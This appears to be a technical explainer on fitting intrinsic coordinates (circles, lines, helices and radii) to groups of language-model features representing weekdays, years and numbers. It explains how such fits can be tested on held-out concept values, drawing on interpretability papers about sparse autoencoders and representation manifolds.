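# Fitting intrinsic coordinates to a group of neural network features and testing them on held-out concept values

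## What it means to give a group of activations a coordinate

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers as it processes it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks produce their outputs, examine these lists to find where and how a network represents a concept. When a concept's values have an order, as days of the week, years and temperatures do, the lists often fall along a curve, with neighbouring values next to each other. A researcher can give each point on the curve a coordinate, fit the curve to some of the values, and check whether the remaining values fall where the curve predicts.

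### Activations, features and centroids

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, an activation at layer 19 has 4,096 entries. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected such vectors from short template sentences, such as "They are 42 years old" with the age varied.

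The vectors come from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A single activation therefore mixes different kinds of information. For example, the activation at the word "Wednesday" in a message about a dentist's appointment carries the day, but it can also carry the word's part of speech, the message's topic and language, and much else.

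Many researchers separate the mixture by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, with most of the weights at zero. These directions are the SAE's features. One of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained has 32,768 features and uses at most 64 of them for any one activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a well-known feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers at Anthropic increased this feature's strength in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge.

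A single feature can represent a bridge well, because a text either mentions the bridge or does not, but it represents a year less well. In most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues examined, some features activated on years with the same last digit, while others encoded the decade. Only together do these features identify the year, so the object of study is a feature group, which is a set of features, or the subspace they span, that a researcher takes to encode one concept jointly.

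A concept value is one setting of a concept, such as Tuesday, 47 or 1985. A centroid is the mean activation over all prompts that share one concept value. For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues used 420 prompts that pair a time with a day, and the mean activation over the Wednesday prompts is the Wednesday centroid.

### From single directions to curves

The idea that concepts have a geometry inside a network began with straight lines. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of an early language model, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction separates male words from female ones. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues stated the idea in general form, that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. In a survey, Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers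 using the name in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis is that all features are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The survey lists the circular arrangement of weekdays among the counterexamples to the strong version.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported that arrangement in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* and defined what it means for a feature to need several dimensions. Roughly, no rotation or shift of the axes can split such a feature into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude don't meet this definition if they vary independently, since each is a sensible feature alone. The two axes of a circle do meet it, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two options. Engels and colleagues note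 that such a feature is still linear in a limited sense, since the circle lies in a flat subspace of few dimensions, though it doesn't fit on a line.

A year later, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) gave a general account of these shapes in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two. For years, the distance is the difference. For dates within a year, it is the shorter way round the calendar, so 31 December and 1 January are neighbours. Their basic hypothesis is that values and activations correspond one to one and continuously, once the researcher has isolated the concept's share of each activation and scaled it to length one. Under this hypothesis, the activations form a curve without crossings if the values form an interval, and a loop if the values form a circle.

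### Angle, position and magnitude

An intrinsic coordinate is one or a few numbers that give a point's position along the fitted shape. It is like a kilometre marker on a mountain road, which measures distance along the road however much it bends. A curve needs only one such number, even if it winds through thousands of dimensions.

The natural coordinate for a cyclic concept is an angle. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, day α has the angle 2πα/7. Wednesday then has an angle of about 103 degrees and is at the point (−0.22, 0.97) on a circle of radius one. Sunday, at about 309 degrees, is one step from Monday on the circle, rather than the six steps it would be on a straight line.

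For concepts that are ordered but not cyclic, the coordinate is a position. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, activations for the years of the twentieth century lie along a single bending curve. Modell and colleagues measured each activation's distance along this curve from the mean activation for 1900, and found that it had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the true year. The spacing is uneven, however, with recent years further apart. When they replaced the year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, distances in the new coordinate had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

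The calendar year and its logarithmic version put the years in the same order, so rank correlation can't distinguish them. But if equal steps in the coordinate mean equal steps along the curve, the midpoint of the curve falls around 1950 on the calendar scale and around 1970 on the logarithmic scale. To predict where a missing year falls, a researcher has to choose a spacing as well as an order, or learn the spacing from the remaining years.

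The coordinate can also be a magnitude, for concepts that vary in strength or confidence. Engels and colleagues noticed an "intensity" direction in their weekday and month groups, which appears in the plots as the radius of the circle. They suggest that the whole shape is more like a cone than a ring, with the angle giving the day. Bhalla and colleagues found a group of features that follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing, which is a magnitude of uncertainty. Some concepts need two coordinates. In the same work, colours have an angle for hue and a separate dimension for lightness.

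Researchers don't know at the start of a study which kind suits a concept. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* compares different shapes for the same feature and reports circles for some temporal concepts, lines for others, and only clusters for still others. Separate clusters provide no path from one value to the next, so a coordinate would only label them.

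### The additive model

To fit a shape, a researcher needs some account of how the concept's share of an activation relates to the rest. The usual one is a sum, and Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes it out in a form that reduces, for one concept, to

x = φ(z) + η

Here x is the activation, z is the concept value, φ(z) is the concept's contribution, and η (eta) is the contribution of everything else in the text. In the message about the dentist, z is Wednesday, φ(Wednesday) is a vector that would be the same in any other sentence about a Wednesday, and η covers the dentist, the grammar and the tone.

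The representation manifold is the set of all points φ(z) as z ranges over the concept's values, provided that φ is continuous and maps different values to different points. Strictly, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close at every point, like the surface of the Earth. Bhalla and colleagues write that their use of the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they take the strict definition as a working assumption.

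The sum also explains why centroids are so useful. Neither φ nor η is visible separately. But suppose η is independent of z, so that Wednesday texts and Thursday texts are alike in everything except the day. Averaging over all texts with the same value then gives

mean of x at fixed z = φ(z) + mean of η

and the last term is the same constant for every value. The centroids therefore trace out the shape of φ, moved as a whole to another place. (The sum leaves that place undetermined anyway, since one can always take a constant from η and add it to φ; Modell fixes it by requiring φ to average zero.) The weak point is the assumption of independence. If the Saturday prompts are mostly about parties and the Monday prompts about offices, the centroids will differ by more than the day. Templates that keep the sentence the same and change only the value reduce this problem, though they cannot remove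 differences in the value words themselves.

With the model in place, a researcher can fit two functions. The forward map goes from a coordinate to a predicted activation. For a circle it is

φ̂(θ) = c + a cos θ + b sin θ

where θ is the angle, the hat marks an estimate, and a, b and c are vectors with as many entries as the activation. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the predicted point travels once around a ring, or around an ellipse if a and b differ in length or are not at right angles. The path it traces is the fitted manifold.

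The inverse map goes from an activation to an estimated coordinate. Engels and colleagues trained the main part of such a map, a linear map from activations to the plane, to send Wednesday activations near (−0.22, 0.97) and activations for each other day near that day's own point. The angle of the output is then the estimated day. Modell's method also uses a linear map, which sends an activation into the concept's subspace. The nearest point on the curve then gives a value of z.

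The inverse map is easier to fit than the forward map because it can use just two directions in an activation, as long as they reveal the day. The forward map must reproduce all of φ(z), including any bends in directions that the inverse map doesn't use. The inverse map can therefore give the right day for an activation even if the fitted curve doesn't pass near that activation.

### The claim under test

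The claim is that a shape fitted on some values of a concept predicts where the others fall. For weekdays, a researcher sets aside every prompt that contains Wednesday and fits the forward map on the other six days. The calendar supplies Wednesday's angle, so no Wednesday activation enters the fit. If the claim holds, φ̂(103°) lies close to the Wednesday centroid. In general, for any value z* outside the fit,

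mean of x at z* ≈ φ̂(z*)

where the constant c in the forward map has absorbed the mean of η. The inverse map gives a companion check: Wednesday activations should come out at about 103 degrees even though the map has never met one.

Holding out prompts while keeping every concept value in the fit is an easier test than holding out values. Modell (2026) fitted a curve of release years to activations from Llama 2-7b for 29,503 songs, films and books, using half the works for fitting and half for testing. With so many works spread over seventy years, nearly every year will have some in both halves. A good score therefore shows that the curve carries over to new titles, but is little evidence that it would work for years left out of the fit.

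A plot that shows the seven days of the week in a neat ring is not enough to establish a coordinate, partly because the activation space has so many dimensions. Seven centroids in a space of 4,096 dimensions will, barring coincidence, be in general position, meaning that none of them lies in the flat space through the other six. For any seven chosen points in a plane, some linear projection (with a shift) then sends the centroids exactly to those points. An unrestricted search for a projection onto the corners of a heptagon will therefore find a perfect one, even if the days are placed in alphabetical order, with Friday next to Monday and Monday next to Saturday.

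Plots from principal component analysis (PCA) are better evidence. PCA finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, without using the labels. Seven days can stand around a ring in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so the calendar order is unlikely to appear by chance. Chance becomes a more likely explanation when the researcher can choose among several pairs of components, and Engels and colleagues showed the pair with the clearest circle, usually the second and third. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of the shape. When Modell and colleagues replotted the weekdays of the model Mistral 7B in three dimensions, the points also moved up and down along the third component. A forward map confined to the flat ring would miss each point by its height above or below the plane.

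A curve through all seven points also adds no evidence. Adding terms in cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ to the formula for the circle gives it seven coefficients for each dimension of the activation, exactly enough for the curve to pass through any seven centroids in any order. The fit therefore has zero error whatever the data. The definition of a representation manifold doesn't help either, because with only seven separate values, every one-to-one assignment of points counts as continuous. The loop that joins the points is an extra hypothesis, and researchers dispute whether activations ever lie on the parts of it between the days.

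Leaving out Wednesday lets a researcher compare calendar and alphabetical order, which looked equally good on the projected heptagon. The plain circle has three coefficients per dimension, fitted to the other six centroids, so its prediction for Wednesday uses no Wednesday activations. The predicted point lies on the arc between Tuesday and Thursday if the days are in calendar order, and between Tuesday and Friday if they are in alphabetical order. The researcher can then measure the distance from each predicted point to the actual Wednesday centroid.

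## Collecting the features and prompts that the fit will use

Before fitting, a researcher must choose a feature group and write the prompts that supply the activations. Both choices affect the held-out test. If the group lacks the directions needed to represent Wednesday, the prediction for Wednesday fails even if the days form a perfect circle in the model's activations. If the topic of the prompts changes with the day, the fitted curve may mostly reflect topic.

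### Clustering features by direction

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by searching SAE features. Two features could rebuild every point on a circle, but both would have to be active almost everywhere. Since SAE training penalises active features, they expected an SAE to learn many directions spread around the circle and to use only a few of them at each point. Neighbouring directions would then be similar, so clustering the features by similarity would find the whole set. On artificial data, an SAE with ten features did spread them around a single circle, and when the data contained two circles in separate planes, clustering recovered both.

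First, they measured the cosine similarity between SAE directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions) and grouped similar ones into clusters. Next, they passed many activations through the SAE, set every feature outside one cluster to zero, and rebuilt each activation from what remained. They dropped activations where no feature in the cluster was active. Finally, they plotted the rebuilt activations on pairs of principal components and looked for shapes, by eye and with two scores based on their definition of a multi-dimensional feature.

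"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them. One cluster contained the days of the week, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Ranking all the clusters by the two scores put the weekdays 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the same scores another way put the months 105th, so the ranking can narrow a search, but someone still has to inspect the clusters.

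For Mistral 7B, whose SAE had 65,536 features, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and took each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear case. The circles also contained words that a researcher writing prompts might not have thought of, such as "weekend", which lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter", which lay between December and January. Anyone fitting a coordinate to such a group has to decide in advance whether these words count as concept values.

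### When a curve is spread over many features

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which SAE features can represent a curve or surface. In compact capture, a small fixed set of features is active at every point, and their directions span the space that contains the shape. In shattering, each feature is active only on its own patch of the shape. Dilution lies between the two. Several features are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the curve, and the whole group is much larger than the shape requires.

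To find out when each occurs, they built a benchmark from 48 known shapes, with six versions each of eight types, including circles, helices, spheres and Möbius strips. Each artificial activation is the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with almost no noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on these sums and allowed between 3 and 25 features to be active at once.

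Their main score, restricted R², measures how well n features rebuild one shape's part of the sum:

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

Here m is the shape's true contribution, m̂ is the version rebuilt from n features, and m̄ is the mean of m. The procedure adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction explains the most of what is left. Under compact capture, a circle should score close to 1 with two features because it lies in a plane, and a helix should do so with three because it spans three dimensions. Capture was best when the SAE could use about four features at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

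Nobody knows the true contributions in a real model, but Bhalla and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with their prompts about ages, days, colours and other concepts. The score levelled off only when the number of features was well above the dimension of each shape, which suggests dilution. This result is an average over concepts and SAE designs, so a given concept in a given SAE may do better or worse.

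Fitting a coordinate therefore requires the whole group of features. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its own work, one feature is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat. The cold feature alone could be zero on both a warm day and a hot day, so it couldn't distinguish them. Similarly, the features for a year's last digit and its decade identify the year only when used together.

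Missing features are most harmful when the researcher rebuilds activations from the features' weights. If the only Wednesday feature is missing from the group, the method of Engels and colleagues drops the Wednesday activations. Projecting the full activation onto the space that the group's directions span is safer, because the remaining directions may already span the plane of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues plotted days and colours using three features for each concept, and found that the projection showed the shape more faithfully than partial reconstructions or raw feature weights did.

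### Grouping features by when they are active

Clustering by direction can miss members of a group. Under compact capture, the features' directions may be almost at right angles, like the two axes of a plane, so their similarity is close to zero. Under shattering, the result depends on how finely the features divide the curve. Suppose they lie at equal intervals around a circle centred on zero. With seven features, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.62, which is above the threshold of 0.5 used for Mistral. With five features, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.31, so the cluster breaks up.

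Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. Counting how often two features are active together is a poor guide, because some features are active on almost everything and others coincide only through a third. They use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. For each feature i, they set sᵢ to +1 if the feature is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

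where the first sum runs over pairs of features and p(s) is the probability of a whole pattern of activity. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between two features, and it is zero exactly when they are independent given the state of all the others.

The couplings are mostly positive in compact capture, where the features are active together, and mostly negative in shattering, where they exclude each other. In dilution they are mixed. An algorithm for finding communities in networks then groups the features by the size of the couplings, ignoring their sign, so a Monday feature and a Thursday feature can join the same group because they are never active together. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues check whether the group's activity varies mainly along a few principal components.

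Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between features on colours, days and temperature, using labels to choose three features for each concept. Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, and so did a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is. Similarity of direction and correlation between feature weights failed to separate them. The test was small, with nine features in all. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training a workaround, because features that respond to more than one thing blur the pattern.

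Individual features also vary from one SAE to another. But when Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs only on the points of a single concept, the coordinate systems agreed closely. Repeating the fit with a second SAE is therefore a reasonable way to check the group.

Some newer designs learn groups from the start. Block-sparse featurizers, which *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies to visual concepts, use blocks of several directions instead of single directions. One block can then represent a whole curve, but *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training may still not put the whole concept in one block.

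### A subspace from labelled centroids

A researcher who already has labels does not need an SAE. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 principal components and averaged them over questions with the same correct answer. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

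Seven centroids span at most six dimensions around their mean, so this kind of subspace is small, and it represents every day in the prompts. It also contains every other difference between the prompts for different days. An SAE group depends less on the wording of particular prompts because its features come from a broad range of text, but it may be incomplete.

Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of subspace in Mistral 7B. They trained one linear map to the weekday circle on five principal components of labelled prompts, and another on the plane from their SAE cluster. They then used each map to change the day in an activation, and measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, where they had trained both maps, the SAE plane had a slightly weaker effect (−2.01) than the labelled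 components (−2.58). When they applied the same maps at layer 6, the SAE plane still had a strong effect (−2.32), while the labelled components had almost none (0.03).

Labelled centroids are easier to use for a first held-out test, because a researcher can leave one value out of them completely. An SAE group is then useful for testing whether the same coordinate appears in directions that were not fitted to the prompts.

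### Varying everything except the concept value

In the additive model, centroids trace the concept's contribution φ(z) only if the rest of the activation, η, has the same mean for every concept value. A researcher can meet this condition by using every context c with each of the seven days in turn, provided the activation for context c and day z is φ(z) + η_c. Every centroid then contains the same average of η_c, so the difference between the centroids for days z and z′ is exactly φ(z) − φ(z′).

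The context includes people's names, the sentence template and the position of the value in the prompt. If Anna appears in every Monday prompt and Ben in every Tuesday prompt, the centroids for those days will also reflect the names. Combining four names, five templates and two positions with seven days gives 280 prompts, in which each day appears once with every combination. The weekday questions in Engels and colleagues' work are similarly balanced. They combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days, so each answer occurs once with each starting day.

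Published prompt sets differ a good deal in how many templates they use. Bhalla and colleagues used a single template for ages, with 99 prompts in total, so each age's centroid is one activation. A smooth curve through those points may be real, but one template can't show whether the curve would look the same in another sentence. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, combined all seven days with 20 templates that don't favour any day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train". When they added phrases before the day, as in "It was late night on Monday", they kept every phrase to two tokens so that the day stayed in the same position. They also included phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", for comparison.

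Gupta and colleagues also applied the matched design to ordinary web text. They took 49,678 excerpts of exactly 16 tokens, each ending in a day of the week, and made six more versions of each by changing only the day. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When they subtracted from each activation the mean over the seven versions of its excerpt, which cancels η_c in the additive model, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. In squared terms, about seven-eighths of the scatter had been a shift shared by all seven days. The rest depends on both the context and the day, which the additive model doesn't describe.

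### Token position, layer and individual activations

In these models, an activation depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position, so the part of a template after the day doesn't affect the activation at the day. For example, "On Monday, she missed her train" and "On Monday, the shop was closed" give the same activation at "Monday". If the researcher reads activations there, the templates have to vary before the day.

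The natural starting point is to read activations at the word that names the day, where Gupta and colleagues found the circle clearest in web text. But the activation at "Wednesday" also represents the word itself. Wurgaft and colleagues partly avoid this by using questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", which has the answer Wednesday without containing the word. But just before the answer, the model is about to name a day. Gupta and colleagues measured a total probability of 0.739 for the seven day names at that point, compared with 0.021 at the end of their own sentences. A curve found there may therefore reflect the coming word more than the concept.

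The best layer depends on the token position. Engels and colleagues saw weekday and month circles in many but not all layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In their weekday and month questions, information about the starting value reached the final token only around layers 15 to 17, so a researcher who reads the final token at a much earlier layer will probably find no circle for that value. Other variables can also hide a shape. At layer 25 of Mistral, the answer day formed no visible circle at the final token until they used regression to remove the effects of the starting day and the duration, which revealed a very clear one.

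Researchers need to keep the individual activations as well as the centroids, because the centroids alone can't show whether they, or a curve through them, lie near real activations. If half the activations for an ambiguous prompt are near Monday and half near Tuesday, their mean looks like an intermediate value, even though there may be no activations there. Gupta and colleagues separated such groups before interpreting their means. A curve through the centroids can also move away from the activations. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports that such a curve drifted further from the activations for 22 letters than for weekdays or months.

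### Choosing features without the held-out value

All the selection steps above can use the held-out value before the fit begins. Bhalla and colleagues used labelled data to pick the best three features for each concept. Engels and colleagues clustered without labels, but recognised the weekday cluster because all seven days appeared in order around a ring. Gupta and colleagues fitted their weekday plane to a random third of the web excerpts and analysed the rest. This held out prompts but not weekdays, since every day appeared in both parts. If Wednesday is held out, even subtracting the mean of the seven matched versions mixes its activations into those of the other six days.

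To hold out Wednesday, a researcher has to remove every Wednesday prompt before choosing the layer, the principal components and the features. This is simple with centroids. The six remaining centroids span at most five dimensions around their mean, and any part of the Wednesday centroid outside those dimensions counts as prediction error.

With SAE features, the rule conflicts with the need for a complete group. If the week is shattered, the Wednesday feature is inactive on the other six days, so a selection based on those days will miss it. Projecting onto the directions of the remaining features avoids this if they span the plane. Grouping features by their activity on general text may also include the Wednesday feature without using a label, but that text contains Wednesdays, as the SAE's training text almost certainly did. The researcher can then claim only that the labelled fit never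 used Wednesday. Adding the feature because it is active on Wednesday would be worse, since it builds the ability to represent Wednesday into the group, and the researcher could no longer test the group on Wednesday as an unseen value.

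## Fitting a shape chosen in advance: circle, line, helix or radius

The simplest way to get a forward map from the centroids is to choose a shape first, then use them to fit only its position, size and orientation in activation space. This needs few centroids, and the shape's formula gives a point for every value of the concept, including values not used in the fit. However, the fit misses any bend the formula doesn't allow.

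### A circle

The forward map for the days of the week is again

φ̂(θ) = c + a cos θ + b sin θ

The cosines and sines are known numbers, so ordinary linear regression finds the vectors a, b and c. With all seven days, c is the mean of the centroids, and a is 2/7 times the sum of the centroids, each multiplied by the cosine of its angle. The formula for b is the same with sines. When a day is missing, the cosines no longer sum to zero, and the researcher has to solve the full regression.

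The prediction for a held-out Wednesday is a weighted sum of the other six centroids, with weights that depend only on the angles. Tuesday and Thursday get 0.56 each, Monday and Friday 0.14 each, and Saturday and Sunday −0.20 each. The negative weights push the prediction outwards, away from the weekend. A plain average of Tuesday and Thursday would fall inside the ring, at 0.62 of the radius from the centre.

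Nothing in the regression forces the result to be a true circle instead of an ellipse, and this affects how to get an angle back from an activation x. Let M be the matrix whose two columns are a and b. Then

(u, v) = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ(x − c), and θ̂ = atan2(v, u)

where atan2 is the version of the arctangent that uses the signs of both numbers, so that it can tell opposite points of the circle apart. The factor (MᵀM)⁻¹ undoes the stretching. On an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, the point for 45 degrees appears at about 27 degrees when seen from the centre, and the formula returns it to 45.

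Engels and colleagues ran the regression in the other direction, training a "circular probe" on five principal components to predict the cosine and sine from the activation. The two regressions differ whenever the data are noisy, because the circular probe minimises error in the plane while the other regression minimises error in the activation. A researcher who wants to predict the Wednesday centroid itself needs the regression that predicts the activation.

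Theory partly explains when a circle should appear. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mostly on the number of months between them. They prove that word vectors learned from such counts vary as cosines and sines of the position in the year. The cosine and sine have equal amplitude, so they trace a circle rather than an ellipse.

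But the same proof gives further pairs, in 2θ, 3θ and so on. In text, the counts fall off roughly exponentially with distance. If they do so exactly, the second pair has at least half the amplitude of the first, and for seven evenly spaced days the plain circle would account for at most about two-thirds of the variance between centroids. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes saddle-shaped "Pringle" manifolds for months and weekdays as well as circles. A ring with an added term in cos 2θ has this saddle shape, because it rises and falls twice on each turn.

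The circle can therefore get the order and spacing of the days right and still miss the Wednesday centroid by some distance. Leaving a day out of the fit also raises the error for that day to exactly 7/4 of what it would be with all seven days included. Adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ terms would help if the theory holds for the model, but six days constrain such a curve only weakly. Months are a better case for it because there are twelve of them.

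### A line, with even or logarithmic spacing

For a quantity with two ends, the simplest forward map is φ̂(t) = c + at, where t is the position, and its inverse is t̂ = a·(x − c)/‖a‖². As with the years in GPT-2, the researcher has to choose a spacing, usually t = z or t = log z for a value z. If the fit uses the numbers 10 and 1,000 and leaves out 100, t = z puts 100 about 9% of the way from 10 to 1,000, and t = log z puts it exactly halfway. A power, t = z^β with β between 0 and 1, gives spacings in between.

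Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared all three spacings in language models using 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. He averaged the activations for each number over five sentences and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of centroids. At the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was strongest, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained only 14–32%. Logarithmic spacing also fit better than even spacing at all 16 layers he tested in Llama and Mistral, and for durations and lengths as well as numbers. All 26 numbers entered each fit, so the fits were not tested on unseen values. His formula also adds a constant to every distance, which a straight line would not do, so the result is stronger evidence about how the numbers are spaced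 than about whether they lie on a straight line.

Cacioli argues that this finding is compatible with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), whose title seems to contradict it, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, which is enough for a linear probe to succeed. The probes in the 2024 paper also all predict log₂ of the number, for numerical stability, so "linearly" there means linear in the logarithm. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also predicts log₂ of the number, from the activation at the last token of each numeral.

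Probes like these are a poor way to measure spacing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared PCA, which ignores the labels, with partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary with the label. Partial least squares fit the numbers better but made the spacing look less compressed than it was, because using the labels biased the projection towards their spacing. With PCA, the spacing was close to logarithmic in Mistral, more compressed than that in LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, and closer to even in some other models. It seems safest to fit the forward map once with each spacing and keep the one that comes closer to the centroids used in the fit.

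A line may also be too simple. For years, which don't wrap around, Karkada and colleagues predict an open curve whose main component rises like part of a sine wave while the next one follows a cosine. The curve looks like a U in those two dimensions, and the remaining components add ripples.

### A helix for numbers

Numbers have digits as well as size, and a line has no place for the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a shape that has room for both:

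φ̂(n) = C · [n, cos(2πn/T₁), sin(2πn/T₁), …, cos(2πn/T₄), sin(2πn/T₄)]

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix with one column for each of the nine terms. With a single period this would be an ordinary corkscrew, where the point turns as it moves along the axis. Here four circles share one axis. The circle with period 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same angle, and the one with period 2 separates even numbers from odd. (Its sine is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the terms do any work.)

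The periods came partly from the data. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for periodic patterns in GPT-J's activations for 360 integers after the first layer, and found clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They chose a period of 100 because its component was large and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they used 361 integers instead of 360, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The first principal component also jumped at 100, so they used only the numbers from 0 to 99.

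They fitted the helix in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B to activations at the first number in prompts such as "27+45=", after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. The first number comes before the rest of the sum, so its activation is the same whatever follows. Each layer therefore has only 100 different activations, and 100 components can hold them all. For the same reason, each helix depends on a single wording of the prompt.

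Their main test was steering, not distance. They gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for the original one, and measured how far the score of the original answer rose. The results for GPT-J, at the best layer for each method, were:

| What replaced the activation | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The real activation for the original number | 8.34 |
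| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components of the real activation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so the number of terms can't explain the difference. The helix also did better than the principal components, even though they are computed from the real activation and the helix is computed from the number alone. On other tasks, the helix did better than the components for subtracting 23 and for telling odd from even, but worse for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number activations may have structure that the helix leaves out.

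Those figures come from fits to all the numbers. Separate checks in GPT-J did hold numbers out:

- They fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and steered with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than the principal components.
- They left out every number ending in 3, fitted a helix with the single period 100, and projected 3, 13, …, 93 into its space. Each landed roughly where it should. They give the example of 93, which fell between 89 and 95.
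- They fitted the helix with the numbers in random order. Steering with it had no relevant effect, which suggests that the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything at all.

The first check does hold out values, but it is a fairly easy test. Each last digit belongs to ten numbers, so holding out a random fifth of the numbers will almost never remove a digit entirely, and the fit can place 47 by combining information from 37 and 57 with information from 46 and 48. The second check removes a whole digit, but its helix had no circle for the last digit, so it couldn't show whether the positions of nine digits on that circle predict the position of the tenth. The obvious next experiment is to run the second check with all four periods.

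Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a straight line to 50 principal components and got an R² of 0.997. But adding numbers by adding their positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. If the R² refers to the predicted number, the typical error is about 1.6, which is enough to shift most answers to a neighbouring number.

### Distance from a centre

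When the coordinate is a magnitude, the natural measure is the distance from some centre c, computed inside the feature group's subspace:

r = ‖P(x − c)‖

Here P projects onto the subspace. Without it, the distance would also include the effects of everything else in the text, and in thousands of dimensions these could outweigh the effect of the concept.

The measured radius depends on the choice of centre. For a cone-like ring, such as the one Engels and colleagues describe for weekdays, a researcher could measure from the middle of the ring, the tip of the cone or the zero vector, and each may rank the same activations differently. Leaving a value out can also shift the centre. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the researcher uses the mean of the six days other than Wednesday as the centre. This mean lies a sixth of a radius from the true centre, on the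 side away from Wednesday. Measured from there, Wednesday has a radius of 1.17 and Saturday and Sunday have 0.85, so the radius appears to vary even though all seven days are equally far from the true centre. The constant c from the regression doesn't have this problem, since six days on a perfect circle are enough to recover the true centre.

One forward map can combine an angle and a magnitude: φ̂(r, θ) = c + r(a cos θ + b sin θ), or, for a cone, c + r(d + a cos θ + b sin θ), where d points along the axis. In both, r must come from a label or the fitted values. If the researcher reads r off the held-out activation, the first formula can reach any point in the plane of the ring, and the test covers only the angle.

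Engels and colleagues have some evidence that the angle is what matters for the day. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they moved the weekday activation to a grid of points, with radii from 0 to twice the normal one and 100 angles, and recorded which day the model then favoured. They read the resulting map as showing that the angle encodes the day. (Whether a short radius means that the day is uncertain is a separate hypothesis.)

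### Comparing shapes with supervised multi-dimensional scaling

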